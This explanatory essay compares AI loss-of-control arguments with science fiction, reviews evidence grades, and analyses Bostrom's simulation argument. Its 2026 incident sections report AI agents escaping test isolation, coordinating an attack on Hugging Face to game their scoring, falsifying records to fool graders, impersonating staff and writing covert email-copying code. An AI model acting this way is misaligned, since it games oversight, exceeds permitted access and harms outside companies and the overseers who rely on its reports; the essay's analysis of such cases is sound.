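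Engineers could design systems that always accept shutdown, but Thorstad argues that the existing proposals make the systems considerably worse at their work. He takes this as a reason to check how serious the danger is before adopting those proposals. Someone more worried might conclude instead that companies in a race will be tempted not to adopt them.

The experimental evidence for these abilities is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that a dangerous system might need. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

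| Grade of the evidence | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation |
| Speculative | Autonomous replication |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. Two studies of whether models can copy themselves had conflicting results. For situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the best study found evidence against it, and the others couldn't distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. For the most dangerous abilities, perhaps no study ever will, because a fully realistic test would be too risky to run.

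The lead reviewer, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. His team also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. Both facts would tend to push the grades up, so the modest grades are more believable. But the review only covers systems available up to mid-2025, so by late 2026 it was missing more than a year of newer systems.

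### Comparing the argument with the film

*The Terminator* is the film that people most often compare with the argument. Five features of its plot are worth checking:

| In the film | Does the argument require it? | What the argument requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | No | A system that can take account of the off switch |
| Hatred of people | No | Goals that conflict with theirs |
| Humanoid bodies | No | Some means of affecting the world |
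| A single moment of awakening | No | Enough ability, however quickly it arrives |
| A war that people can win | No | A system that people can't stop |

The technical argument for loss of control doesn't require the machine to be conscious, as Skynet becomes in *Terminator 2*. The machine's planning only has to take into account that people could switch it off, as a chess program's planning takes into account that it could lose its queen.

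Campaigners complain about the machines' hatred of humans more than any other feature of the story. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that every early article about its work on AI "had a Terminator in it", although real systems have no malevolence. But the film doesn't really contain this hatred, because Skynet attacks to protect itself, which is close to the third premise. *The Matrix* fits the complaint better, because one of its programs compares humanity to a plague.

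An AI system on a server could act without a body by paying people, persuading them or breaking into other computers. Loss of control might still involve weapons. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems seek influence, and he later said he counted control of the military as a central example of that influence.

An intelligence explosion might look quite like Skynet's sudden rise, but the International AI Safety Report, which Uuk and colleagues cite, also describes a passive loss of control that is closer to Butler's letter of 1863 than to *The Terminator*. People hand over more and more decisions because they trust the systems or fear their competitors, until nobody can check the decisions any more.

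The war in the film contradicts the argument, since a system that people can defeat in battle has not escaped their control for good. Loss of control does not require a winner either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control without an AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption.

### The fallacy of fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to argue at length that AI could destroy humanity, wants to keep films out of the discussion. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time, people first respond to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treat these stories as historical cases, even though they don't believe the stories are true. Someone who asks "didn't that lead to nuclear war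 in *The Terminator*?" is reasoning as if the war had happened on some other planet.

Yudkowsky admits to having treated fiction as evidence himself. When somebody cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* to make a point about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, and only then realised that the character was fictional.

Stories make poor forecasts partly because writers choose events for drama. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning wouldn't be much fun to watch, though that outcome may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. Correcting for drama wouldn't be enough, because a novelist has to choose one outcome and then add details, each of which makes the whole story less likely. A forecaster can instead give one outcome a 30% chance and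 another 20%.

The effect is easy to see with numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system will one day seize control of the world. This figure and the others in the table are invented for the example. Each percentage in the second column assumes that everything above it has happened:

| Event | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system seizes control of the world | 10% | 10% |
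| It was in charge of a country's nuclear weapons | 20% | 2% |
| It began by starting a nuclear war | 25% | 0.5% |
| It hunts the survivors with humanoid robots | 10% | 0.05% |
| The survivors defeat it | 10% | 0.005% |

The full story has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening. If somebody proved that this exact story could never happen, the chance of an AI seizing control would fall only from 10% to 9.995%. Finding the film funny or frightening is therefore no reason to dismiss the danger or to believe in it.

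People often judge an event more likely when it comes with a plausible story, even when prediction is their job. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters who were asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but both events happening can't be more likely than one of them happening.

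Yudkowsky makes a similar point using information theory, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. He calls the plot of *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, meaning its odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. With 98 bits of evidence, the odds would rise to 1 to 4, and another seven bits would make them 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the plot worth considering, and somebody who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the step of finding that evidence.

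The same arithmetic applies to the technical argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a version with six premises, about events by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
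5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If each of the six steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 53% chance. At 80% each, it falls to 26%, and at 50% to under 2%. So someone can find every step more likely than not and still think the conclusion improbable. But this is only one route to catastrophe. Passive loss of control, for example, doesn't require any agent to seek power, and its probability would have to be added to get the total risk.

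### "AI risk is like Terminator"

Other people who worry about AI think it is a mistake to disown the film. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper was asked whether *The Terminator* was "for real". She said that the danger didn't look much like the film and called robots with a deep loathing for humanity ridiculous. A writer called skluug argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, that she should have said yes, apart from the time travel.

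According to the essay, the film's story is plausible for the same two reasons that AI is a real danger: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. An expert who denies the resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave listeners wondering what they have misunderstood. The essay also accuses experts of motivated reasoning, saying they call their own concern different because they know the film sounds silly. But the part that sounds silly is machines wiping out humanity, which the experts are warning about too.

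Yudkowsky and skluug are mostly answering different questions. A film can resemble a real danger without being evidence for it, just as a realistic novel about an earthquake in Tokyo can't be used to predict when one will happen. Skluug is right about Skynet's motives, and experts who say the film is about hatred have misremembered it.

Its two-part summary leaves out too much, though. Large governments are more powerful than any of their citizens and don't share all of their goals, but most don't exterminate anyone. Explaining why AI would be worse requires the second and third premises, which the essay treats as optional detail. Thorstad disputes those premises, so a listener who has only heard the *Terminator* version won't know what the disagreement is about.

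### Is the argument itself science fiction?

Some critics think the technical argument is science fiction, like the films. The philosopher Luciano Floridi titled his 2022 article "Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI". The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whom Thorstad cites, deny that engineers can build machines powerful enough for the argument to apply.

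"Science fiction" is a partly fair description of where the idea came from, since Turing and Good both mentioned fiction when they wrote about machines taking control. But the idea's origin has no bearing on whether the premises are true, just as submarines and moon landings proved possible after appearing first in novels.

The more serious version of the charge is that the evidence is imaginary. Yudkowsky himself warns against relying on such evidence in his essay, using the example of a person who has never followed a rainbow but treats the gold they would supposedly find there as proof that they are right. Russell's cancer machine is open to the same criticism. It illustrates a misspecified goal, but nobody has observed it, and when Thorstad tried the idea on a real model, the result differed from the story.

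Thorstad's approach is more useful than calling the argument science fiction. He grants that some premises are partly true and asks how much evidence there is for the strong versions. Ng's comparison has also aged badly, because by 2026 there were many capable AI agents to study and in 2015 there were none. In its first report, in September 2026, the United Nations scientific panel on AI treated loss of control as a practical threshold instead of a doomsday scenario. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

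### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. It meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the outside world, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The news came out later that month, and some people online named 22 July "Skynet Day". WTOP's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) compares the incident with *The Terminator*, *Jurassic Park* and *2001*, but adds that Skynet "is not at hand".

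Some computing and security specialists were suspicious of the first announcement, according to HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?*. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat.

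The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how their work would be scored. In November, Russell said instead that the agents had gone to steal information to do well in an exam. The investigators' version is better supported, because they read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had got the answers, and were looking for a way to fool it.

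For people who accept the technical argument, the incident is good evidence for its first two premises. Hundreds of agents pursued a goal for days and divided the work among themselves. OpenAI wanted to measure their ability, but the agents pursued a passing score, which is reward misspecification on a far larger scale than in the bucket and tomato examples. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. This weakens Thorstad's suggestion that models that understand their instructions well are unlikely to go badly wrong.

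Thorstad wrote in June that wanting money doesn't make most people rob a bank. In July, hundreds of agents pursuing a better score did something comparable to bank robbery, so his comparison with ordinary people now looks too generous to the agents. But Thorstad also distinguished bank robbery from world domination, and nothing in the investigators' report suggests that the agents sought power over people for its own sake or for any purpose beyond the test.

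Evidence for the third premise is mixed. The agents sought access and information that would help them, as the premise predicts. But some, unlike Skynet, volunteered to fail their own tasks or end their own runs so that the others could learn something. This behavior is still compatible with instrumental convergence, which treats survival as a means to an end. An agent may lose little by stopping if a thousand others are pursuing the same end.

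For the fourth premise, the agents got past OpenAI's safeguards, and Hindustan Times reports that the company detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. But OpenAI then found and contained them. Uuk and colleagues describe a classification that sorts losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to reverse. The incident falls well short of the strict kind, which is both severe and lasting. Russell says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computers, but the investigators did not examine that.

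Sceptics can point to the setting as well. OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software, so attacking one more company was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent that books flights. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they falsified parts of about 7% of the records the team examined, apparently as small tests of ways to mislead the scoring software.

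The investigation had its own limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from the report. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that the team had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice the model lying about what it found, but they were not confident they would have.

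Reactions varied even among people who had expected something like this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure reflects her alarm more than a measurement, since nobody knows how much further there is to go. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story.

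That is a fair point against critics who treat resemblance to fiction as a sign that a claim is false. But a prediction that comes true supports only the part of the argument it came from. Researchers had predicted that agents would cheat on tests and ignore limits, and these agents did. The prediction that more capable agents would take power from humanity is still untested.

### Other incidents in 2026

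Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models reached real systems during tests because somebody had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In one, according to Hindustan Times, a model attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. This looks more like confusion than a hidden goal. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training meant to make its models harder to manipulate.

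The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The 8% rise is weak evidence that agents are getting worse, because people were also using more of them and watching them more closely.

In October, AI agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, which publishes the FrontierMath tests. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. Some of the agents posed as Epoch AI's staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this. The case is closer to the story of Williamson's humanoids, who caused a disaster by following their instructions. It is weaker evidence that AI develops goals nobody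 intended, because people had told these agents to be relentless.

These cases might have very different causes, such as a badly chosen reward, a mistaken belief or an instruction taken too literally. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. Answering the second question would help more in assessing loss of control than counting incidents.

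## The simulation argument

If computing power keeps growing, computers might one day both outthink human minds and run them. A large enough computer could then run billions of minds, including copies of people who lived in the past, and we could fairly ask how we know that we are the originals. Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power underlies some of the forecasts, wrote in his 1992 essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" that future minds could replay human history many times over, and that the present moment was almost certainly one of the replays.

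Bostrom turned the idea into a careful argument in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003). His conclusion is more modest than Moravec's, and many retellings overstate it.

### Doubt, deception and simulation

People often confuse Bostrom's argument with an older sceptical one. In 1641 the philosopher René Descartes imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about everything he saw and touched. Modern philosophers prefer a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences. In both cases, the sceptic claims only that you can't rule the possibility out and gives no reason to think it likely.

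In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have conquered humanity and keep people in pods, where a computer gives them the illusion of ordinary life in 1999. The hero, Neo, has a body in one of the pods, so he can wake up and leave. The machines use the bodies for energy. Bostrom calls this plot "ridiculous" in *The Simulation Argument* (2003), a newspaper version of his paper. A body gives off no more energy than its food contains, so burning the food directly would work better.

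In Bostrom's scenario, the computer simulates a person's brain along with its surroundings, so the person has no body outside the simulation to wake up in. The 1960s novel *Simulacron-3*, in which the inhabitants of a simulated city are themselves programs, is a closer match than *The Matrix*. The difference matters because the argument depends on large numbers of simulated people, and programs are easy to copy, while each prisoner in *The Matrix* needs a pod.

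Bostrom (2025) explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that his argument also differs from scepticism in its starting point. The sceptic begins with doubt and demands a reason to give it up, while Bostrom assumes that the world is much as science describes it and asks what that implies about future computers. If we knew that only a tiny fraction of people were simulated, he would see no reason to worry about being one of them.

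### Three alternatives

The summary of Bostrom's paper puts the conclusion in terms of us. Humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, or any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. "Posthuman" here means having developed the technologies that we can already see are physically possible, especially powerful computers. The paper itself uses fractions, and argues that at least one of these statements is true:

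1. The fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to a posthuman stage is close to zero.
2. The fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations is close to zero.
3. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is close to one.

The argument does not show which of these is true. Someone who thinks that nearly every civilisation destroys itself can accept the argument and still be confident that we are not simulated. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a simulation, a "substantial probability" and usually declines to name a number. He notes that people often accept the argument and then call one alternative obvious, but they disagree about which one. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

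Retellings tend to omit the first two alternatives. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, describes Bostrom as concluding that simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones, so you are probably simulated. This follows only if civilisations usually survive and some of them are interested in running simulations.

Evidence against one alternative makes the others more likely. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 40% to extinction, 40% to lack of interest and 20% to simulation. If humanity then came close to posthuman technology with no serious danger in sight, and this ruled out extinction, the other two probabilities would rise proportionally, to 67% and 33%.

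### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the fraction of all civilisations that reach the posthuman stage and run ancestor simulations, and let *N* be the average number that each of them runs. For every real history there are then *pN* simulated ones. If all histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

*f* = *pN* / (*pN* + 1).

Take 10,000 civilisations, and suppose that those which run simulations run 1,000 each. If *p* is 0.01, then 100 civilisations run simulations and produce 100,000 simulated histories alongside the 10,000 real ones, so 91% of people are simulated. If *p* is 0.0001, a single civilisation produces 1,000 simulated histories and the figure falls to 9%. How small *p* must be to keep us safely real depends on *N*:

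| Fraction that run simulations (*p*) | Simulated people if *N* = 1,000 | Simulated people if *N* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 50% |

The table shows why it isn't enough to suggest that most advanced civilisations would find the project cruel or dull. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, offers a better reason for them to abstain. A civilisation might itself be simulated, and running its own simulations would then use up its simulators' computing power, which could lead them to shut it down. Bostrom replies on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that this risk would have to deter nearly every civilisation. A few civilisations that valued simulations more than safety, or a few members of a civilisation who ignored everyone else's interests, could still produce most of the people like us.

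Bostrom's reason for expecting *N* to be huge is a rough calculation in the 2003 paper:

1. A brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure comes from the retina, by the method Moravec used, and the higher one from the number of connections between nerve cells and how often they fire.
2. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each. At 30 million seconds a year, that is 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human experience.
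3. Simulating all of it therefore takes about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's paper gives totals roughly ten times lower, which seems to be a slip.)
4. A computer with the mass of a planet, built to designs that already looked feasible on paper, could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.

Even at the higher figure, such a computer would simulate the mental history of humanity in about 15 millionths of a second. Nobody has built anything like it, and the estimate of its speed could easily be far too high. But a computer a trillion times slower would still finish in about six months, and a civilisation might last for millions of years.

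The calculation covers only brains, but Bostrom thinks simulating their surroundings would add little to it, because the simulators need to include only what people notice. Video games already draw just the part of the world that a player is looking at, and a simulation could fill in distant stars or the inside of a rock when somebody examined them. If a simulated person did notice a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rerun the simulation from an earlier point.

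### A mistake in the formula

The formula assumes that civilisations which run simulations have about as many people in their early history as those which don't. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) was the first to point out in print that this assumption might not hold. Marcin Kulczycki is a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Poland.

Suppose there are only two civilisations. In one, 10,000 billion people live and die without reaching the posthuman stage. The other reaches it after only 100 billion people and runs ten simulations of its history. With *p* at one half and *N* at ten, the formula gives 83% as the share of people who are simulated. But there are 1,000 billion simulated people and 10,100 billion real ones, so the true share is 9%. With more extreme numbers, all three alternatives could be false at once.

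Bostrom and Kulczycki's simpler repair is to assume that civilisations that run simulations are not too different in size from those that don't. A millionfold difference is no problem, because *N* could be far larger than a million. If the civilisations that run simulations had 100 billion people beforehand, the others would need an average of 100 million billion to break the argument. With a steady population of 20 billion, reaching that total would take around 100 million years, by which time one would expect a species to have died out or developed the technology.

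Their other repair uses what we know about our place in history. They rank everybody by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor, in the early 1970s. Each history that reaches computers contains exactly one person ranked, say, one billionth. In the example above, if both civilisations invent such a processor, there are two real people with that rank and ten simulated ones. The simulated share is therefore ten out of twelve, or 83%, the same figure the formula gave, and how long the bigger civilisation lasted no longer affects the result.

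In a draft paper, Wehr (2017) disputes both repairs. He tried to write them out in formal logic and corrected the errors he found in each, but he argues that the corrected versions are much less impressive. He also complains that words like "significant" and "extremely small" make the conclusion sound stronger than it is. The table above partly supports him, since a *p* of one in ten thousand sounds "close to zero" but is far too large if *N* is a million.

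### Could a simulated person be conscious?

This arithmetic matters only if a computer can have experiences. Bostrom assumes that it can, provided it runs the right program in enough detail. Philosophers call this substrate independence, the idea that a mind depends on the pattern of activity and not on the material that carries it out. He treats it as a common view in the philosophy of mind and doesn't argue for it at length.

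One argument that a computer could simulate a brain relies on a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) sets out this argument and rejects it. It objects that the simulation would require a mathematical model of the brain and measurements of its starting state, and that we have neither. It also claims that the mind as we experience it can't be modelled at all. The lack of a model today is no objection to Bostrom, who is writing about civilisations with far better science. The claim that the mind can't be modelled would defeat his argument if it were true, but that is the point on which the two sides disagree.

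Even a perfect model of a brain might not be conscious. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) compares it to a perfect simulation of a rainstorm, which never makes the computer wet. But simulating some processes does carry them out. A simulated calculator adds, and a simulated chess player can beat you. The comparison with rain supports this argument only if consciousness is more like wetness than like addition, and nobody has established whether it is.

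A sceptic about conscious machines could therefore reject the argument at the start. Or they could suppose that the simulators attach living brains to a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*. This would not require conscious machines, but the simulators would have to grow and feed each brain, so there would probably be far fewer simulated lives.

### Should your confidence match the fraction?

Bostrom argues that if 99% of people like us are simulated, and you have no other relevant information, you should be 99% confident that you are simulated. He calls this the bland indifference principle and supports it with an analogy to a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If you know only that 60% of people carry it, you should be 60% confident that you do. He also points out that if everybody bet on being simulated, 99% of them would win.

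The philosopher Brian Weatherson was willing to accept that most human-like beings are simulated, which is more than Bostrom accepts, but he rejected this last step. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), he considered five readings of the principle and concluded that it is either false or too weak to support Bostrom's argument without an unjustified assumption.

Weatherson's main example is a perfectly rational woman called Rat, who knows that 90% of human-like beings are Sims, his word for conscious simulated people. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking beer in a rocking chair, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and she is confident that nobody else has had quite that experience. Weatherson then invents the word "suman" for a human who has had this experience or a Sim who hasn't. Hardly anybody has had it, so nearly all Sims are sumans, and about 90% of human-like beings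 are sumans. If Rat bases her confidence on these fractions, she should be about 90% sure that she is a Sim and about 90% sure that she is a suman. But she can't be both, because a Sim who has had the experience isn't a suman.

Bostrom replied in print that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle. Bostrom means it to set how confident you should be that you are a Sim before you consider your particular experiences. If a Sim is just as likely as a human to have those experiences, considering them doesn't change your confidence.

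This seems to deal with Rat. If evenings like hers are equally common among Sims and humans, her toe is no evidence about whether she is a Sim, and she stays at 90%. But it is strong evidence against her being a suman, since somebody with that toe is a suman only if she is human, so her confidence in that drops to 10%. Her confidence in being a suman would stay unchanged only if such evenings were 81 times as common among humans as among Sims. There is no reason to expect that, and ancestor simulations are meant to reproduce ordinary lives.

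Weatherson has two replies that don't depend on invented words. First, having no reason to think an experience favours either side is different from having a reason to think it favours neither. Second, evidence may consist of more than experiences. On some theories of knowledge, a person who sees a dagger has better evidence than a person who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell which they are. A human who sees her own hands might then have evidence that no Sim has. People who aren't convinced by such theories in the case of hallucinations probably won't be convinced by them here either.

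A simpler objection is that we could be living before any simulations exist. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Bostrom on this point at length in 2019. Bostrom answered that simulated people can't tell which generation they belong to either, so if everyone guessed that they came before the simulations, almost everyone would be wrong.

### Can you trust simulated physics?

Bostrom bases his estimate of what computers could do on physics, which we learned by observing the world. If that world is simulated, our physics may not apply to the computer that runs it. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Jonathan Birch (2012) argues that Bostrom is inconsistent, because he must assume that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computing but no evidence that we are made of flesh and blood, which would override the indifference principle. Birch thinks it very odd to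 trust our knowledge of exotic computers more than our knowledge that we have hands.

Bostrom answers that if we are not in a simulation, our physics is sound, his estimates hold, and one of the three alternatives follows. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true anyway.

The second half of this answer overlooks the possibility that you are simulated even though most people are not. Birch imagines simulators who need a computer the size of a galaxy to run one person, and who give that person the false impression that computing takes few resources. They would only have to simulate the experience of seeing powerful computers, not build the computers themselves. This adds a fourth possibility to the three in Bostrom's list, that you are simulated in a universe where simulations are rare.

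Birch then argues that the indifference principle no longer helps. In his version of the DNA example, 60% of people apparently carry the sequence, but only non-carriers can rely on being told the true figure. He doubts you should still be at least 60% confident that you are a carrier.

The mathematics supports Bostrom on this point. Suppose the indifference principle is correct, and take 1,000 equally likely cases in which 90% of people are simulated. You are simulated in 900 of them and real in 100. Now suppose you learn only that *if* you are real, the fraction is 90%. This rules out cases in which you are real and the fraction is different. It leaves the 100 real cases and all 900 simulated ones, perhaps along with others in which you are simulated but the fraction is lower. Your chance of being simulated is therefore still at least 90%.

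Birch would do better to reject the indifference principle from the start, because ordinary perception is evidence for a real world. He allows an exception if you know that somebody has made a simulated duplicate with exactly your experiences. You might then reasonably wonder which of the two you are while still trusting your physics, since the real one's physics would be correct and you would share it. This exception doesn't help Bostrom's argument, because his simulations needn't contain exact duplicates of anyone.

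### Odds just under even

In "A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument" (2020), the astronomer David Kipping tried to calculate the probability that we are simulated. He merged Bostrom's first two alternatives, since both involve practically no simulations. That left two hypotheses, one with simulations and one without, and he began by giving each a probability of 50%.

If there are no simulations, we are certainly real, and if there are, we are probably simulated, though we could still be in the original world. If these two possibilities are equally likely, and the second means 1,000 simulated worlds and one real one, the chance of being simulated is 50% × 1,000/1,001, or 49.95%. It stays below 50% however many simulations there are. Kipping also counted the fact that we have not created such simulations ourselves as slight evidence against being simulated. If we ever created them,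 the hypothesis without simulations would be false, and we would almost certainly be simulated too.

The result depends almost completely on the 50% he started with. If he had given Bostrom's three alternatives equal probabilities, the answer would have been just under one third. He considered 50% generous, because a theory with simulated worlds inside a real one is more complicated than one with only a real world. So the calculation shows how a person can accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still think we are probably not simulated, but it doesn't measure anything about the world.

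It is also compatible with what Bostrom believes. According to Harris, Bostrom has defended a probability of around 20% that we live in a simulation, and the philosopher David Chalmers suggests about 25%. Neither figure is far from what Kipping's method would give someone who thought extinction or lack of interest more likely than not.

### Is it physically impossible?

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy that a computer would need to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or the Earth in low resolution. He concluded that all three were impossible, or would take an absurd amount of energy, on any computer that obeys our laws of physics. Bostrom responds that critics like Vazza assume a complete simulation, which the argument doesn't need. That is slightly unfair, because Vazza's low-resolution simulation leaves out a great deal. But it would still have to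 calculate physics finely enough to match our measurements of fast-moving particles called neutrinos, whereas Bostrom's simulators could just invent the instrument readings. Vazza allowed that a computer in a universe with very different physics might be able to simulate ours.

Physicists have also proposed looking for signs of a simulation. In 2014 Silas Beane and two colleagues suggested that if the simulators divided space into a grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might arrive unevenly from different directions. They acknowledged that programmers already know how to reduce such effects. In 2017 two physicists argued that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Some news outlets reported this as proof that we are not simulated, but the simulators could have quantum computers.

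Such replies defend the simulation hypothesis but also weaken it, because they make it very hard to refute. If the simulators can fake any measurement, no experiment can count against it. Bostrom accepts that a decisive test is unlikely, but he thinks evidence about whether civilisations survive can test the hypothesis indirectly. He would also prefer that nobody ran a decisive test, because simulators who wanted to study an ordinary civilisation might end the program once its inhabitants learned they were simulated.

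*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) claims that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible". It relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach, and that computers could not reproduce all of physical reality because they only follow algorithms.

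*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. In the Game of Life, a simple program in which squares on a grid turn on and off by fixed rules, no general method can tell whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out, but any laptop can work out the next step. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, someone would have to find a physical process that needs the answer to an undecidable problem to move from one moment to the next, and nobody has found one. Even if somebody did, Bostrom's simulators would only have to imitate how the process looked to us.

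### Would a simulated world be real?

Chalmers argued in his book *Reality+* (2022) that living in a simulation would not make life an illusion. Chalmers (2024) sums up the book in three claims: the objects around us would still be real, we can't know that we are not in a simulation, and life in one could be good. On his view, a simulated table is a real table made of bits. We didn't conclude that tables were unreal when physicists found that they were mostly empty space, and learning that they were made of data would be a similar discovery.

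*The Simulation Hypothesis* explains that this stops the argument from turning into general scepticism. You might not know whether you are simulated, but you would still know that there is a table in front of you. The philosopher Terry Horgan disagrees, holding that people in a simulation would be systematically wrong about their surroundings. Bostrom finds it unhelpful to ask whether a simulated world would be "really real". It would be one part of reality, which would also contain the computer and its builders.

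If Chalmers is right, Birch's objection is weaker. Simulated people would have real hands, so knowing that you have hands would be no evidence against being simulated. But Birch would still be right that simulated physics may tell us little about the builders' computers.

Whether we are simulated may make little practical difference. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2001 that people who might be simulated should live more for today and try to be entertaining, in case their simulators were watching. Bostrom considers such reasons weak and recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals.

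### Musk's "one in billions"

At a technology conference in 2016, Elon Musk argued that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Forty years earlier, he said, the most advanced video game was *Pong*, which had two rectangles and a dot, and now millions of people could play together in realistic three-dimensional worlds. If games kept improving at any rate, he expected them to become indistinguishable from reality eventually. Because people would play these games on billions of devices, he put the chance that we are in "base reality", the original unsimulated world, at "one in billions".

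Musk's confidence goes far beyond what Bostrom's argument supports. To justify it, he would have to almost rule out two other possibilities: that nearly all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, and that nearly all the survivors lose interest in running them. Someone who gives those two possibilities a combined chance of 1% should put the chance of living in base reality at about 1% or more, at least ten million times Musk's figure. He said that civilisation might end before it produced such games, and that we should therefore hope we are simulated, but he left this possibility out of his odds.

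The progress of video games is also weak evidence for Musk's premise. Games have improved in pictures and sound since *Pong*, but that doesn't make their characters conscious. The conscious people in a game are the players, who have bodies outside it. His examples therefore fit *The Matrix* better than they fit Bostrom's scenario. If each player needs a real body, there can't be billions of simulated players for every real one.

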